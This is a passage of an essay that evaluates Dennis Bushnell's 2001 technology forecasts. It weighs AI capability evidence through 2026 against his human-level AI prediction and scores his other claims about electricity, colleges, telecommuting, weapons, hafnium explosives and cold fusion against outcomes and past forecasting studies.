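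By the end of 2025, machines had passed the easier test. In July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, which about a tenth of contestants win. The best public models also outscored people with doctorates on difficult science questions in their own fields.

Machines came closer to humans in creativity. In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (2026), Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues asked several models to name ten words as different in meaning from one another as possible, a task that 100,000 people had also done. GPT-4 beat the average person, but the more creative half of the people scored higher on average than every model. Naming unrelated words is a narrow test of creativity. Si and colleagues tested something closer to real work in *The Ideation-Execution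 Gap* (2025), in which 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out an assigned research idea from either a person or a model. Reviewers in an earlier study had rated the models' ideas as more novel, but after the researchers carried out the ideas, scores fell much further for the models' ideas than for the human ones.

Machines were much further from replacing people. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. Its best published result of 2025 was just under five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A model that fails at half of all afternoon-long tasks is too unreliable to replace a programmer.

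Results on tests of paid work varied widely with how well defined the work was. OpenAI had professionals from 44 occupations compare its models' work with that of human experts, without telling them which was which. The tasks came with clear instructions and all the necessary files, and the professionals rated the work of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, as good as or better than the experts' about 71% of the time. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents 240 real freelance projects, including architecture, video and game design, and the best agent finished 2.5% of them to a standard a client would accept.

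On the replacement reading, then, the forecast was false at the end of 2025.

### A year later

Bushnell wrote "circa", so December 2026 is still within his range, and the evidence has changed a great deal. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof invents a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November and settled a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. On 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on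 one sphere* (2026).

These results are much better evidence of creativity than lists of unrelated words. It is no longer reasonable to say that machines are less creative than nearly all humans, at least in mathematics.

They have also improved at choosing what to investigate. For *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn set eight open-ended problems in AI research and had Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 human experts design experiments for a separate coding agent to run. On each problem, the model needed less than half as much computing as the best human attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models' efficiency by this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025. That trend implies that the best model in December 2025 was roughly a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts, so machines probably overtook the experts during 2026.

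METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) gives a limit of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks. That is more than three working days, but the measure still allows the model to fail half the time. The tasks also have answers that a computer can check, unlike much of the work people do for a living.

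Paid work has changed less than the test results suggest. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). American unemployment was 4.0% in November. Employers are slow to reorganise, so these figures could lag well behind what the machines can do. But they are hard to explain if cheap machines could already take over most office jobs.

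### Whether human-level AI has arrived

Sexton (2025), in *What is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity?*, a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, reported that some experts believed AGI had already arrived. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, four scholars at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that current models qualify as AGI by the standards used for humans. They said that people ask more of machines than of each other, since nobody expects one person to be an expert in everything or denies that a person is intelligent because of a few odd mistakes.

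Others think the models still lack something basic. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues divided human intelligence into ten broad abilities and compared models with a well-educated adult on each. GPT-5 scored 57% overall but zero for storing new long-term memories. This is a serious gap if the aim is to replace people, because a new employee who forgot each day's work overnight would never learn the job. Developers can partly work around it by having models keep notes, but notes don't capture everything a person learns from a year of practice.

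The disagreement is mostly about which of these standards to use, and Bushnell's slide does not make clear which one he meant. His forecast was right, including the date, by the standard Chen and colleagues propose, but wrong about 2025 by the replacement standard. Machines had come much closer to the replacement standard by the end of 2026, but had not clearly met it. Kurzweil, who had treated the software separately, may prove to have had the better date. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he still expected human-level AI in 2029.

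Some forecasters expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happened this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's proofs. Its question was also harder than the one Bushnell raised, since no person outperforms the best lawyers, accountants and programmers all at once.

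## The other forecasts in the slides

Besides robots and thinking machines, Bushnell's briefing made forecasts about electricity, universities, office work, lifespans, farming and explosives. These forecasts help test his method, because a sound method should have worked on them too, while a large number of guesses would produce a few hits among many misses.

Only a claim with a date or a measurable outcome can be scored. Where Bushnell gave no date, the natural deadline is about 2025. He expected small, cheap sensors to be everywhere, and anyone whose phone has a camera, a microphone and a satellite receiver would probably agree that they are, but he gets no credit for this forecast because he gave no number to check.

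| Claim | Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers "initially available" in five years | Could a customer buy or use one by 2006? | First sale in 2011 | Five years late |
| Computers used 15% of all power in 2001 | Share of US electricity | About 3%, including the power used to make them | Wrong |
| Computers would use 60% of all power by 2010 | Share of US electricity | About 2% for data centres, plus a few per cent for other equipment | Wrong |
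| 40% of private and 15% of public colleges would close by about 2025 | Number of US colleges | About 4,200 in 2000 and 3,900 in 2020 | Wrong |
| 100 million telecommuters would at least double in 15 years | Americans working mainly from home | 4.2 million in 2000 and 7.6 million in 2016 | Nearly right on growth |
| OECD scenarios for shares of world output in 2020 | Relative size of economies | China close to the US or ahead, depending on the measure | Not a forecast |
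| People would live much longer | US life expectancy at birth | About 77 years in 2001 and 78.4 in 2023 | Wrong |
| Seawater farming would solve energy, water and warming | Production on a large scale | Small pilot farms | Wrong |
| Beam weapons would become prevalent | Are they in common use? | A few lasers in service | Too early at best |
| Blast wave accelerators and slingatrons would launch weapons over long distances | Has anyone built one that can? | No | Wrong |
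| Hafnium isomers would make powerful explosives | Can anyone release the energy on demand? | No | Wrong |

### Computers and their effects

Quantum computers use the behaviour of atoms or tiny circuits to do certain calculations that would take an ordinary computer far too long. Bushnell's forecast that they would be "initially available" within five years was modest, since it required only that somebody could get one. The Canadian company D-Wave made the first commercial sale, to the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, in 2011. Its machine handled only one family of problems, and physicists argued for years about whether the quantum effects made it any faster. IBM put a small general-purpose quantum computer online for anyone to use in 2016. Bushnell's date was therefore five or ten years too early, depending on which machine counts.

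His figures for electricity were much worse, including his figure for 2001. They resemble the consultant Mark Mills's 1999 claim that computers used 13% of American electricity. Mills and Peter Huber wrote in Forbes that the digital economy would use half of the grid's electricity within a decade. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked by counting the equipment and measuring how much power it drew. They got about 2% for office and network equipment, or 3% including the power used in manufacturing.

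The forecast for 2010 failed partly because computers were becoming more efficient. Jonathan Koomey, one of the Berkeley researchers, later found that the number of calculations computers could do per unit of energy had doubled about every year and a half since the 1940s. Bushnell relied on rapid growth in computing elsewhere in the slides, but this forecast makes sense only if each calculation kept using nearly as much energy as before. Even in 2023, during the AI boom, data centres used only 4.4% of American electricity.

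The forecast about colleges probably assumed that online teaching would take their students. Online teaching did spread, and by 2022 about half of American students were taking at least one course online, mostly from ordinary colleges. Many for-profit colleges opened and closed, so total closures were higher than the small net fall suggests, but most traditional colleges survived. Better video doesn't replace the degrees they offer, which employers recognise, or the four years of living among other young people that some of them also offer.

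Bushnell's most accurate forecast in this group was about telecommuting. His starting figure of 100 million looks far too high unless it included people who only occasionally worked at home. But the number of Americans working mainly from home grew 1.8-fold between 2000 and 2016, close to the doubling he expected. It jumped to about 27.6 million in 2021 because of the pandemic, which was not part of his reasoning. The technology was good enough well before most employers were willing to use it.

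The slides use figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which published two scenarios for 2020, one with slow economic reform and one with fast reform and freer trade. *OECD Scenarios*, an article on the study, states that the faster one "is not a forecast", so neither scenario should count against Bushnell.

The result also depends on how one compares economies. The OECD's *The United States and China are the two largest economies* puts each country at around 16% of world output in 2017 after adjusting for differences in prices. At market exchange rates, the American share was 24.5% and the Chinese share 15.2%. Still, China's economy grew from a ninth the size of America's in 1990 to three quarters by 2020, according to a note from the Paris School of Economics.

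### New weapons and new physics

Beam weapons damage a target with concentrated energy, usually from a laser. They are appealing against cheap drones because each shot costs only a few dollars in electricity. Israel used lasers to shoot down drones in 2024, and its military received the first of a more powerful type, Iron Beam, in December 2025. The American armed forces also have a few lasers. But a laser has to stay on the same spot for several seconds, and fog and dust weaken it, so militaries still rely almost entirely on guns, missiles and jamming to stop drones. If lasers become common over the next few years, Bushnell's forecast will have been a few years early.

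His two long-range launchers have done worse. A blast wave accelerator would push a projectile along rails by setting off explosive charges behind it in sequence. A slingatron would swing a spiral track around in small circles, so that an object inside speeds up like a marble in a swirled bowl. Either could in principle throw cheap munitions a very long way without a rocket. In 2013 a company tried and failed to raise $250,000 from the public for a small slingatron. The difficulties include building a guidance system that can survive the enormous acceleration, and the heat of moving through dense air at many times the speed of sound.

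The hafnium forecast relied on one disputed experiment. An isomer is an atomic nucleus stuck in a high-energy state, and a gram of one hafnium isomer stores about as much energy as 300 kilograms of TNT. The isomer normally releases this energy over decades. In 1999 Carl Collins of the University of Texas at Dallas reported that X-rays from a dental machine had sped up the release slightly. In 2001 a team at Argonne National Laboratory tried a much stronger X-ray source and found no effect. The Pentagon funded more research anyway, but nobody has produced an explosive from the isomer.

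Seawater farming would irrigate coastal deserts with seawater to grow salt-tolerant plants, which would provide food and fuel, save fresh water and take carbon dioxide out of the air. In 2019 an Etihad airliner flew from Abu Dhabi to Amsterdam partly on fuel made from such plants, but they came from a two-hectare farm, which is far too small to change the climate. Bushnell also expected biological attack to become a serious part of war. No large biological attack is publicly known, although a small one killed five people in the United States in the autumn of 2001.

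### How much pixie dust there was

Two of the energy sources Bushnell included do not fit well with his assurance that the slides contained "no pixie dust." One was "low-energy nuclear reactions," a later name for cold fusion, the nuclear fusion that two chemists claimed in 1989 to have produced in a jar at room temperature. Other laboratories mostly failed to repeat their result. Reviews for the US Department of Energy in 1989 and 2004 did not find the evidence convincing, and in 2019 Google-funded researchers reported that they had found no sign of cold fusion in several years of careful experiments.

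Zero-point energy is real, but it isn't a fuel. Quantum mechanics implies that even empty space has some energy, and physicists have measured its effects. However, this is the lowest energy that space can have, so it has no lower state to drop to, like water that can't turn a waterwheel because it has nowhere lower to flow.

If the assurance was a promise to avoid unknown physics, then Bushnell did not keep it, although he did have some data. Cold fusion had a decade of disputed measurements, and the hafnium claim had the experiment with a dental X-ray machine. But he does not seem to have asked whether anyone else could reproduce the results, which would have removed some of the least plausible items from the slides.

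### How other long-range forecasts fared

The best-known comparison is with *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. It lists 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?" and counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better.

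About 45% of the forecasts passed. About 80% passed in computers and communication, but no more than about half did in any of Albright's eight other fields, which included defence, aerospace, materials and health. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and widespread business use of computers. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

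Albright thought computing was easier to forecast because its capabilities had been rising and its costs falling for years before 1967. Falling costs also let more people experiment, which produced further improvements. His explanation fits Bushnell's results better than a simple division between computing and everything else. Cheap guided weapons and faster supercomputers both followed trends already visible in 2001. Quantum computers are computers too, but they had no price trend to follow because nobody had yet sold one.

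It is hard to know which trends will last. The British economist John Kay points out that someone in 1966 who extrapolated recent progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the one large field where they would have expected too little. Albright's advice works best when a trend has a reason to continue. For example, cheaper chips create a bigger market, which pays for the next generation of chips.

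Military forecasts show a similar pattern. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) asked ten senior US Army scientists to score the accuracy of 81 forecasts from 0 to 1. Other people had made the forecasts in the 1990s, mostly for 2020. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about gathering and using information averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about vehicles, weapons and protection. The lowest-scoring category, at 0.50, was weapons fired at targets in plain view, which includes lasers.

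### Scoring forecasts without probabilities

Bushnell's forecasts compare poorly with Kott and Perconti's average, but their rule was generous. They counted a technology as available if a tested prototype existed in any technologically developed country, even if no army had adopted it. They also left out forecasts too vague to assess. By their standard, Bushnell's beam weapons would easily count as available, although his launchers and hafnium explosives still would not.

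Other rules give very different results. Kott and Perconti cite a study by Fye and colleagues, which found that only 14% of technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were successful. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within a margin of the predicted year equal to 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. A five-year forecast could be wrong by a year and a half, so Bushnell's forecast of quantum computers would fail. A forecast made in 2001 for 2025 could be wrong by about seven years, so his beam weapons could arrive as late as 2032.

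Nobody appears to have published a score for the briefing before. The fact-checks by Lead Stories and McManagan covered whether it was a plot, not whether its forecasts were accurate. A score would mean more if Bushnell had given probabilities. If he had given hafnium explosives a 5% chance and cheap cruise missiles 80%, the failure of the first would not count against him, and one could check whether about four in five of the things he rated at 80% happened.

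Kahn and Wiener came closer to doing this. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected nearly all 100 innovations to arrive on time, which would make them hugely overconfident. He supports this reading with their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, whose probabilities work out at between about 17% and 83%, so the innovations on the main list must have been more likely than those. But Muehlhauser notes that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same items, so it is hard to know which successes were impressive and which were obvious.

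Bushnell could reasonably include long shots, because his audience in Orlando was preparing for future enemies, and even a small chance of an explosive thousands of times more powerful than TNT would be worth watching. But planners also have to decide how much to spend on each threat. The slides were little help with that, because they presented an explosive based on one disputed experiment alongside missiles that were already getting cheaper.
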